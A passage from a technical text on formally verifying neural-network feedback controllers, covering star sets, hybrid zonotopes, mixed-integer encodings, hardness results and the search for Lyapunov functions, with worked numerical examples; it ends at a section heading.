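A star set contains all points c + a₁v₁ + … + a_p v_p whose weights a₁, …, a_p satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only confine each weight to [−1, 1]. With more inequalities a star set can represent any polytope, including what remains of a zonotope after a cut. The star-set algorithm handles each layer as follows:

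1. It applies the layer's weights and constants to c and to the vectors v. The inequalities stay the same.
2. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest input. If the input is never negative, nothing changes. If it is never positive, the algorithm sets the neuron's output to zero.
3. If the neuron is unstable, it makes two copies of the star. One gets the extra inequality "input ≥ 0". The other gets "input ≤ 0", and its output becomes zero.
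4. It discards any copy whose inequalities have no solution, and treats the next neuron in every copy that is left.

In the running example, the initial star is x = a with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, and the two neurons receive a and −a. The first neuron is unstable, so the algorithm splits the star at a = 0. In the half with a ≥ 0, the second neuron's input −a is never positive, so that neuron is stable and needs no split. It is also stable in the other half, where −a is never negative, so two stars remain instead of four. In both, the command is −a and the next state is 1.2a − a = 0.2a.

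### One binary variable per unstable neuron

The star-set algorithm computes the whole reachable set. If the tester only wants to know whether the loop can reach a particular unsafe set, they can often find out with less computation by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), an early paper on closed loops, says that the verifier Sherlock uses such programs to bound a network's output.

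For a neuron with input z in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the standard encoding of y = ReLU(z) uses a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. To cover several control steps, the program repeats these constraints for each step, so 100 unstable neurons at each of 50 steps give 5,000 binary variables.

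A solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the encoding into the triangle relaxation. In the running example, this bounds the next state to [−0.5, 0.5]. That proves |x| stays at most 1 for that step, so the solver can stop without trying any patterns. If the first bound is too loose, the solver uses branch and bound, splitting on whether a δ is 0 or 1. In the example, it has to do this to find the true maximum of 0.2. In the worst case the solver still runs one linear program for every pattern, but it rarely has to visit them all.

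### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores the binary choices in the set itself. It has a centre, ordinary generators with weights in [−1, 1], and binary generators with weights of either −1 or 1. Linear equations link the weights. With n binary generators, the set is a union of up to 2^n convex pieces.

In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) build the graph of a single ReLU from three copies of one parallelogram, a middle copy and two shifted ones. The middle copy overlaps one shifted copy exactly along the flat half of the ReLU and the other along the sloping half. A binary weight selects which shifted copy is used. This takes four ordinary generators, one binary generator and two equations. A network with n neurons needs 4n ordinary generators, n binary generators and 3n equations. Each further control step adds the same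 number of each, plus one equation per state variable.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, use an earlier construction that splits the set at each unstable neuron, as the star-set algorithm does, and then merges the halves into one hybrid zonotope. Each merger more than doubles the number of binary generators in the worst case, so 20 unstable neurons can produce over a million of them, compared with 20 in the construction by Ortiz and colleagues.

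The compact construction grows only linearly, but it postpones the exponential work until a tool checks the set. After ten steps of the running example, it describes a tiny interval around zero with 81 ordinary generators, 20 binary generators and 70 equations. The 20 binary weights have about a million combinations, and all but two of them contain nothing except the point 0. To check whether the set meets an unsafe region, a tool still has to solve a mixed-integer program over all 20. The main advantage of the construction is that a tool can build the representation of the network once and reuse it, since, as Ortiz and colleagues point out, it stays valid when the initial set changes. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same exact representation during training.

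In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) let the user cap the number of binary variables. Their method ranks all unstable neurons, across all layers and time steps, by the area of the triangle that would enclose each one. It treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. In the running example, both triangles have area 0.5. With no binary variables, the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Treating only the first neuron exactly gives [−0.2, 0.5], and treating both exactly gives [−0.2, 0.2].

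### Counting the pieces

With m unstable neurons there are 2^m on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons, but most of them never occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines divide the input plane into pieces. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, so it adds at most k pieces. Fifty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 pieces.

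With more inputs the lines become planes and hyperplanes, and the limit on the number of pieces for n inputs is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(50, i) for i from 0 to n. That is 251,176 pieces for four inputs and about 18 million for six. The limit therefore depends strongly on the number of inputs, even though the number of patterns does not. In deeper layers, a neuron's switching boundary bends wherever it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer, so the single-layer limit no longer applies.

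Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, cite N^n as a better empirical estimate than 2^N of the number of pieces for a network with N neurons and n inputs. Their own small examples had even fewer. A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons had 166 pieces, compared with 400 under the N^n estimate and about a million under 2^N. They also warn that nobody has shown how to predict the number accurately without enumerating the pieces, and that a few hundred neurons can produce 100,000 to a million.

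Over several control steps, the count depends on what the loop does to its pieces. In the running example, the piece [0, 0.2] stays on its side of zero for ever and never needs another split, so there are still two pieces after ten steps. A different controller for the same plant, also with two neurons, behaves very differently:

u = 1 − 3.2 · ReLU(x) − 0.8 · ReLU(−x).

The loop is then x(k+1) = 1 − 2|x(k)|, which maps each half of [−1, 1] onto the whole interval. Each piece splits in two at every step, giving 1,024 pieces after ten steps and about 10¹⁵ after 50. Every piece is the same interval, [−1, 1], so a tool that merged them after each step would handle at most two. Merging is harder in several dimensions because the union of two polytopes is usually not a polytope.

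Trained networks seem to fall between these extremes. Vincent and Schwager trained one with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict the next state of a time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system. One step had 248 pieces and ten steps had 33,946, an average increase of about 73% per added step. This is well short of doubling, but still exponential if it continues.

### What the hardness theorems imply

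The basic decision problem for a single network is whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. Katz and co-authors proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer.

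Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. If one exists, the on/off pattern of the network's neurons is a short proof of it, because a single linear program can then find a violating input. But no algorithm can find that pattern in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

The theorem describes how computing time grows with network size. Any particular controller has finitely many patterns, so a program can always work through them eventually, and the theorem sets no minimum time for doing so. The hardness result does not apply to networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, because their number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Many controllers read only a few measurements, which makes one control step much easier to analyze than the theorem might suggest.

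Over a fixed horizon of T steps, a loop with an affine plant is equivalent to one ReLU network about T times as deep as the controller, so the question stays decidable. Exact analysis can still become difficult as T grows, even for a small system. The stretching loop above has one state and two neurons, but its number of linear pieces doubles at every step.

Without a time horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis discuss this undecidability for piecewise affine systems in *A Survey of Computational Complexity Results in Systems and Control* (2000), and Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem covers neural control loops. A particular loop may still have a short proof.

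### Where exactness ends

Exact methods need the network and the plant to both be piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are, and few ARCH benchmarks seem to meet both conditions. Spacecraft docking has a linear plant but a tanh controller, and air drag makes the cruise control plant nonlinear.

Approximating a nonlinear plant with straight lines can lose little precision. For speeds between 20 and 32, a straight line approximates the drag term 0.0001 v² to within 0.0018. A tool can use the line and add the error as a bounded disturbance, which gives an enclosure barely larger than the true set. Plants with strongly curved dynamics need many such lines. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) extends hybrid zonotopes to nonlinear plants and general activation functions, but computes enclosures rather than exact sets.

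Another way to handle a nonlinear plant is to train a ReLU network to imitate it, which makes the whole loop piecewise affine. The computed sets are then exact for the imitation, but its difference from the real plant still has to be bounded. Even a linear plant is difficult to handle between control instants, because its state follows a curved path. Most solvers also use rounded numbers, so a program's output may not be exact even when the method is.

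### Exact sets and enclosures on the same loop

In 2022, Zhang and Xu ran exact and approximate methods on a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line, with position and velocity as its two states. A three-layer ReLU network controlled the force. The initial set was two separate squares, and the horizon was two control steps. The error in the table is the excess size of the final set each method computed, as a fraction of the exact set's size.

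| Method | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| Exact, a list of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Linear programming | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Linear programming, initial set split | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programming | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programming, initial set split | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

The linear-programming method comes from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which introduced it as a faster alternative to semidefinite programming, another kind of convex optimisation. It was the only approximate method faster than the exact ones, but its final set was more than four times the true size. When Zhang and Xu split the initial set to get a tighter result, the method took 16 times as long as the hybrid zonotope method, and its final set was still 23% too large.

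On small problems like this one, approximating can therefore require more computation than it saves. But the number of pieces can't grow much in two steps, and a two-part initial set may favour a method designed to represent unions. The comparison gives little indication of what would happen over 50 steps.

A second test computed a single step for a four-state model of lateral vehicle motion. Computing the exact set took 0.062 s. Relaxing all its binary weights gives the smallest convex set around it, which was only 8% larger, so the exact set was nearly convex. Computing the relaxed set took 0.079 s because the exact set has to be computed first. Relaxing would save time only in later steps, which would start from a simpler set.

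The 2026 study by Zhang and Xu covers five time steps of a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network (one that keeps an internal memory from step to step) with 4 units imitates the plant, and another with 8 units imitates its controller. The number of unstable neurons rose from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5, so nine binary variables were enough for exact sets. With only two, the method gave visibly larger sets. The study doesn't report running times or set sizes. Exact computation is easy at this size, so the example shows that the adjustable cap on binary variables works but not how far it scales.

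### Network sizes in isolation

Complete verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check the network alone, outside a control loop. The VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks include the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs and 300 neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Both tools based on star sets, nnenum and NNV, entered both benchmarks, but they did not necessarily solve them.

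The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the total number, because only unstable neurons require a split. If the input set contains only tiny changes to one image, most neurons in a huge network stay on or stay off. A controller with 100 neurons may be harder to verify if its initial set is wide enough to make nearly all of them unstable.

The tools also avoid exact computation for as long as they can. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV uses exact star sets only after simulation and two enclosures have failed to settle the claim, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer program only for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a technique from logic solvers to record impossible combinations of on/off choices so that it doesn't explore them again. The star-set tools came fifth and sixth of seven.

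Exact methods differ in how soon they can report a violation. Layer-by-layer methods don't complete any piece of the input space until they reach the last layer. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm instead starts from one piece, works out which neurons are on or off there, and finds the neighbouring pieces by switching the neurons whose boundaries it crosses. Each piece can be checked as soon as it is finished, so the algorithm can report a violation before it has covered the whole input space.

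They tested this on four ACAS Xu networks, checking whether each network ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For the two networks that violated the rule, their program found a violation in 0.01 s, while the fastest existing exact method took 5 to 7 s. For the two that satisfied it, their program had to check every relevant piece and took about twice as long as the existing method (20 and 32 s against 9 and 17 s).

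### Regions of attraction from exact pieces

Running the exact computation backwards can prove convergence for all time. Vincent and Schwager look in each piece for a fixed point, a state that the loop maps to itself, by solving Cx + d = x, where C and d now describe the whole loop. The fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of C have magnitude below 1. They then construct a small polytope around a stable fixed point, from which the loop is guaranteed to converge to that point, and compute all states that enter this polytope after one step, two steps and so on. These states all belong to the fixed point's region of attraction.

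In the running example, the interval [−0.1, 0.1] can serve as the starting polytope. The loop multiplies the state by 0.2, so the states that enter this interval within one step are [−0.5, 0.5], and within two steps [−2.5, 2.5]. The last interval contains the initial set, which proves the second claim, that x converges to 0. Vincent and Schwager's procedure accepts only fixed points in the interior of a piece. Here 0 lies on the border between two pieces, but they have the same map, so merging them solves the problem.

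The largest example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a network that takes only camera images as input. The model of the full loop combines three networks: one that predicts the image from the aircraft's position and heading, the controller, and one that approximates the aircraft's motion. The combined loop had 93,298 pieces, which took 44 hours to compute, and two stable fixed points. At most one of these can be the intended state, rolling straight along the centreline, so the modelled aircraft settles into the wrong state from some starting points, which a test lasting a few seconds could easily miss.

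The backward computation covered 51 steps and described the two regions with 13,805 polytopes. It was feasible partly because the loop's map was continuously invertible. The set of states leading into a connected region is then also connected, so the program can ignore pieces that do not touch that set. For the oscillator, this reduced the search over ten steps from 33,946 pieces to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. Vincent and Schwager did not train their networks to be invertible in this way and were surprised to find the property so often, so a certifier should not assume that a new controller will have it.

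## Searching for a Lyapunov function

The backward computation just described can prove convergence for all time, but it works only if the loop is piecewise affine, and the taxiing aircraft's loop had 93,298 pieces. A Lyapunov function proves the same kind of claim with one inequality about a single control step. This method doesn't require reachable sets or a piecewise affine loop, but the function is hard to find.

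### The theorem

In the discrete-time theorem from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction κ of its value at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state)

This must hold throughout a set S that contains the target and that no run leaves. S then lies in the region of attraction.

The inequality covers one step, but the next state is also in S, so the inequality applies there too. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its initial value, so V tends to zero. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, V can be small only near the target, so the state converges to the target. The verifier checks every state once instead of following sets from step to step, so its errors can't build up over time as they do with enclosures.

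In the running example, V = x² works on the first try. The next state is 0.2x, so V falls to 0.04 of its value at every step and κ = 0.96. The set where V ≤ 1 is [−1, 1], and no run leaves it because V never rises. One inequality proves both that |x| stays at most 1 and that x converges to 0. It also implies that any run starting in this set has |x| below 0.01 within three steps, because V is then at most 0.04³ = 0.000064, which is less than 0.01² = 0.0001.

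The set S is nearly always a sublevel set, meaning the states where V is below some value ρ. If V is below ρ now and the inequality holds, V is below ρ at the next step too. The inequality has to hold throughout the sublevel set, so Li and colleagues also require the next state to stay inside the region the verifier has checked.

For the defective controller from the section on testing, x² decreases from every start between −0.9999 and 0.9999, and the failures begin exactly at the positive end of this range. Every negative start converges, but the certificate covers only those above −0.9999, because the sublevel sets of x² are symmetric about zero and can't extend further on one side.

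### A stable system where squared length fails

With two state variables, the obvious choice of V can fail even for a simple stable system. Take x(k+1) = A x(k) with A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], or written out,

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, next x₂ = 0.5x₂.

The second variable halves at every step, and once it is small the first one nearly halves too, so every run converges to zero. But the squared length x₁² + x₂² is not a Lyapunov function for this system, because it can increase from one step to the next. From (0, 1) the next state is (2, 0.5), and the squared length rises from 1 to 4.25 before falling to 4.06, 2.27, 1.004 and 0.39 over the next four steps.

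For linear systems, a standard equation produces one that works. Solving

AᵀPA − P = −I

for the symmetric matrix P, where I is the identity matrix, gives P ≈ [[1.333, 1.778], [1.778, 13.185]]. The corresponding function is V = 1.333x₁² + 3.556x₁x₂ + 13.185x₂². From (0, 1) it falls from 13.185 to 12.185 and then to 7.935.

The equation makes V fall at each step by exactly the squared length of the current state. V is the sum of the squared lengths of all states from the current one onward, here 1 + 4.25 + 4.06 + 2.27 + … = 13.185, and each step removes the first term. The same sum is a Lyapunov function for any loop whose runs converge fast enough, but for most nonlinear loops nobody knows a formula for it.

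Many other Lyapunov functions work for this system, and some give much tighter bounds on the convergence time. With the P above, V falls by at least 7.4% per step, which guarantees that the state's length drops below a hundredth of its initial value within 152 steps. With V = x₁² + 100x₂², V falls by at least 63% per step, which guarantees the same drop within 14 steps. The run from (0, 1) takes 13 steps.

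### Forms for the candidate

**Quadratics.** For a nonlinear loop, an engineer can approximate the system at the target with a linear one and solve the same equation. If the approximation is stable, the resulting quadratic is a valid Lyapunov function in some neighbourhood of the target. The calculation takes on the order of n³ operations for n state variables, according to *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013), which treats the continuous-time version. The quadratic's sublevel sets are ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions), which may fit the region of attraction badly. The method also requires the loop to be differentiable at the target, where a ReLU network may have a corner.

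**Sums of squares.** If the loop's equations are polynomials, V can be a polynomial too. In continuous time, V must be positive and its rate of change along every run, which is also a polynomial, must be negative. Even checking that a given polynomial of degree four is never negative is NP-hard. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe the usual workaround, which is to require that V and the negative of its rate of change are both sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, and a semidefinite program can find suitable coefficients for V efficiently.

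The program grows quickly with the degree of V. For a cubic plant with n states and a V of degree 2d, its size is on the order of C(n + d, d + 1), which for 12 states is 364 at degree 4 and 4,368 at degree 8. Although a ReLU is not a polynomial, y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, which are all polynomial conditions. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) uses a description of this kind to derive a matrix inequality whose solution proves that a feedback loop with ReLUs is stable.

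**Networks that are positive by construction.** V can also be a neural network. An ordinary network g may be negative anywhere, so the verifier would have to check positivity as well as decrease. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare forms that remove the first check. The simplest is

V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε · (|x₁| + … + |x_n|),

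which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere whatever the weights of g. If g is an input-convex network, whose weights between layers can't be negative, V is also convex and its sublevel sets have no dents or holes.

A third form, the PLNet, is V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where the network G stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V(x) therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|², so the ratio ν/μ limits how elongated a sublevel set can be. The choice of ratio matters in the two-dimensional example, where V has to decrease from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) even though |x|² rises 4.25-fold. This requires ν to be more than about 2.06 times μ. With a smaller ratio, training cannot produce a valid V.

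In continuous time, the rate of change of V is its gradient multiplied by the state's velocity, so it is zero at any critical point, where the gradient is zero. A single critical point away from the target therefore invalidates a smooth candidate. *PolarNet* (2026) addresses this with a network form that has only one critical point.

**Zubov functions.** Most candidates certify only part of the region of attraction. A theorem by Zubov describes a function W that is 0 at the target, rises to 1 at the edge of the region and therefore marks it out exactly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use versions such as

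W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ |state|^p dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future run from x, and a and p are positive constants. It is finite if the run converges fast enough and infinite if the run never converges, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With a sum over steps in place of the integral, the same formula applied to the defective controller would reach 1 at 0.9999 but stay below 1 for every negative start, so it would not share the symmetry problem of x².

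Computing the integral exactly would mean simulating every run until it converges. Li and colleagues (2025) instead simulate a short stretch and use the network's value at the end of it in place of the rest of the integral. They found that even a stretch of 0.01 s helped.

### The learner and the verifier

Training adjusts V at sampled states, but the theorem needs the inequality at every state. Most methods for neural candidates therefore alternate between two programs:

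1. The learner proposes a candidate V.
2. The verifier looks for a state where V does not decrease as it should.
3. If it finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and adjusts V.
4. The two repeat this until the verifier proves the inequality or the time runs out.

A small search on the two-dimensional example illustrates the loop. Suppose the learner may only propose functions of the form x₁² + c · x₂². It starts with c = 1, and the verifier returns the counterexample (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 4.25. V falls there only if c is above 5.33, so the learner tries 6. The verifier returns (1, 1), where V rises from 7 to 7.75. V falls there only if c is above 7, so the learner tries 8. The change in V is now −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the verifier accepts after two counterexamples.

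If V is a network, the learner trains it by gradient descent on a penalty such as ReLU(V(next state) − V(state) + δ), which is zero at states where V falls by at least the margin δ. Since a formal check takes far longer than a gradient step, most methods also search for counterexamples by gradient. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) draws random states, moves each one in the direction that most increases the violation, stores the results and trains on everything stored so far. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains on random starting samples, violations found by several search algorithms, and counterexamples from the formal solver. A gradient search can miss violations, so a sound verifier has to do the last check.

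The controller can stay fixed during this process or change along with V. A certifier who receives a finished controller has to keep it fixed, and if it isn't stable, no candidate will pass. Joint training can repair the controller where V doesn't decrease, but the certificate then applies only to the repaired controller, and engineers have to evaluate its performance again.

Joint training also needs a good starting point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that it often fails from random weights because a random controller may make the loop unstable, and no V can decrease along runs that diverge. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from the linear approximation at the target. They then train V to decrease under that controller. Finally, they train both networks together, keeping each counterexample from the formal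 verifier in the training data for the following rounds.

Li and colleagues (2025) agree that the loop mainly refines pairs that already almost work. Without a good start, counterexamples accumulate faster than the learner can eliminate them. A linear regulator provides a good start, but it may confine the search to a small region around the target. Their first stage instead uses a Zubov function to choose training states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. The estimated region may collapse towards the target if all the states are outside it, and nothing makes it grow if they are all inside. Random sampling rarely gives such a mix because the region can be very small. For a cart-pole, the one they eventually found took up less than 1% of the training domain. They also enlarge the domain during training to include the furthest states that converging runs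 visit.

Another variant, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds inside the learner. In the version Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, the learner divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to improve the bounds. Gradient descent can do this because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights. Where a bound remains too weak, the learner splits the box and continues.

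### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

Mathematicians proved in the mid-twentieth century that every stable system has a Lyapunov function. But as Ahmadi and Parrilo point out, these results, called converse theorems, give little help in finding the function except for simple classes such as linear systems. They guarantee that a function exists in a very broad class, such as all continuously differentiable functions, while a program has to search a narrower one.

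Polynomials are not always enough, even if the system itself is a simple polynomial. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found this example with two states:

rate of change of x = −x + xy, rate of change of y = −y.

Every run converges to the origin. The Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves this, but no polynomial of any degree can. The proof in Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), compares a candidate's values at two points on the same run. x grows exponentially while y is large, then shrinks. A run that starts at (k, k) reaches (e^(k−1), 1) after a time of ln k, so a run from (10, 10) reaches (8103, 1) in 2.3 s. A Lyapunov function has to be smaller at the second point than at the first for every k. But a polynomial's value grows exponentially with k at the second point and only like a power of k at the first.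 (If the polynomial doesn't depend on x where y = 1, the same argument works with another value of y.) The logarithm in V cancels the exponential, so V falls from about 105 at (10, 10) to 19 at (8103, 1).

*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials is a Lyapunov function for this system over the whole plane either. A quadratic does work near the origin, because the linear approximation there is stable, as Ahmadi and El Khadir note in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018). They also give a system of degree seven for which no polynomial works even near the origin.

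Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that polynomials always suffice for homogeneous systems, in which all terms have the same degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disprove this with a cubic system in two variables. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, it is

rate of change of r = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), rate of change of θ = r².

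During each half turn, the state's distance r from the origin grows by a factor of up to 34 and then shrinks by a larger factor, so a full turn reduces r by a factor of about 535. The function r² · e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases steadily because its second factor offsets these swings. At a fixed distance, its value varies with direction by a factor of about 22,000. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no positive polynomial of any degree can vary with the angle as this system requires. A ratio of polynomials does work for this system.

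These are extreme cases. In the last two systems, the linear approximation at the origin does not determine whether the origin is stable, whereas engineers usually design controllers so that the approximation is clearly stable. The examples mainly show that the form of V matters, since a search can fail completely with one form and succeed with another that fits on one line.

### How hard the question is

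Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, nobody can say in advance what degree it needs. In *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011), Ahmadi proves that the necessary degree can be arbitrarily high for cubic systems with only two states. He also gives a system for which a homogeneous polynomial of degree 4 works but none of degree 6 does, so a search over homogeneous polynomials of a higher degree can fail where a lower degree would succeed. The sum-of-squares requirement can also make the search fail. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares Lyapunov function of the same degree.

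Ahmadi also proves that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems. His reduction turns a logic puzzle with yes/no variables into a degree-four polynomial V that is never negative, and that is zero somewhere other than the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The system moves downhill on V. If V is zero only at the origin, every run converges there, but a run that starts at any other zero never moves. Deciding whether the system is stable therefore decides whether the puzzle has a solution. Ahmadi and Parrilo extend the result to a question closer to certification, whether every run that starts within distance 1 of the target converges to it.

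These results allow for an easy case, in which the linear approximation at the target is clearly stable. A program can then prove convergence from nearby starting points in polynomial time. It is harder to show how far the region of convergence extends.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether all runs converge to the origin. The proof builds on earlier work showing that stability is undecidable for systems whose variables saturate at −1 and 1. A ReLU network can reproduce this saturation exactly as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. Safety over an unbounded time horizon is also undecidable, by Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem.

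No formula can therefore give a network size for V that always suffices. For any fixed size, Tarski's procedure can determine in finite (though possibly enormous) time whether some choice of weights satisfies the Lyapunov conditions. With such a formula, the procedure could decide stability, which Korda's theorem rules out. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves that stability is also undecidable for model predictive control, a widely used method that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

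A failed search is therefore little evidence that the loop is unstable. Nishinaka and colleagues state that if the matrix inequality in their method has no solution, one can conclude nothing about stability. A search may fail because of the form of V, the training, the verifier or the controller, and the failure alone does not show which.

### Controllers that miss the target

Sometimes the search fails because the controller does not bring the system all the way to the target. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to collect reward, and stopping slightly off target may lose very little of it. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, report that controllers trained this way often converge only to a neighbourhood of the target.

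If the controller in the running example added a constant 0.01 to every command, the loop would be x(k+1) = 0.2x(k) + 0.01 and would settle at 0.0125. No Lyapunov function for the target 0 would exist, because a run that starts at 0 moves away. But x² would still decrease whenever |x| is above 0.0125, which proves that every run gets arbitrarily close to the interval [−0.0125, 0.0125]. If that is accurate enough, the engineer can certify convergence to that interval, or redefine the target as 0.0125 and use (x − 0.0125)².

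Long and colleagues leave out a small ball around the target for this reason. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave it out because the Lyapunov function's decrease shrinks to zero there and numerical solvers can't confirm its sign. Either way, the certificate no longer proves convergence to the target.

A controller may also make the system oscillate. With u = −2.2x, which two ReLU neurons can produce, the running example becomes x(k+1) = −x(k). A trajectory starting at 1 then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The safety claim holds, but a Lyapunov function would need V(−1) < V(1) and V(1) < V(−1), so none exists. If a search keeps failing, a few long simulations can reveal such behaviour before anyone spends more time training V.

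### Allowing V to rise for a few steps

Many good controllers move away from the target before they approach it. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth to build up momentum before it can stand upright. An ordinary Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout such a manoeuvre, which makes it complicated. Long and colleagues use a relaxed condition that permits temporary rises:

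(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x₀).

Here x₁, …, x_M are the M states after x₀, and the weights σ are non-negative numbers that average at least 1. With M = 1, the condition is the ordinary strict decrease.

In the two-dimensional example, squared length does not always decrease at each step, but it satisfies the relaxed condition. With all the weight on the fifth step, the condition requires only that squared length be smaller after five steps than at the start. This holds from every start, because five steps shrink it to at most 0.393 of its initial value. Four steps are not enough, because from some starts the squared length is still 0.8% above its initial value.

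Under the relaxed condition, a run may leave the sublevel set before it returns. The run from (0, 1) starts on the unit circle and reaches a distance of 2.06 from the origin, so a relaxed certificate for the unit disc proves that the state converges but not that it stays within the disc. An engineer who needs both has to prove safety separately or use the ordinary condition.

The relaxed condition suits controllers from reinforcement learning because their training often also produces a natural candidate, the value function. This function estimates the total future cost from each state, much like the sum of future squared lengths that solved the linear example. But training usually discounts future costs, multiplying a cost k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. The value then falls from one step to the next only where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ) times the value. Long and colleagues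 add a trained correction to the value function and, for controllers that are already trained, train a second network to choose the weights σ.

The motivating example is the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with a discounted optimal controller, which is stable exactly when the discount factor γ is above 1/3. An existing one-step test proves stability only for γ above 0.809. The method's two-step version lowers this threshold to 0.623, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3. However, the example makes the ordinary Lyapunov condition look weaker than it is. Whenever this loop is stable, it multiplies x by a factor smaller than 1 in absolute value, so x² is an ordinary Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3. The one-step test has a higher threshold because it works from the costs without using that factor.

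For controllers already trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence that the relaxed condition holds comes from sampling. Long and colleagues checked 10,000 random states for a pendulum with M = 15 and a million for a cart-pole with M = 20, and found no violations. By the zero-failure formula, fewer than about 0.05% of the pendulum's states and 0.0005% of the cart-pole's violate the condition, at 99% confidence. This is strong statistical evidence, but not a proof of stability. They formally proved stability only for controllers that they trained together with V, with M no larger than 3 and fixed weights. The certified regions were larger than with M = 1, but verification took longer because the verifier has to bound V over several successive steps of the loop, which brings back some of the error growth that a one-step condition avoids.

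## Proving the Lyapunov conditions over a region

After training produces a candidate V, the verifier must prove that V decreases along trajectories throughout a region. Most verifiers work on boxes, but the Lyapunov theorem requires a set that no trajectory leaves, and boxes often don't meet this requirement.

### Why decrease on a box is not enough

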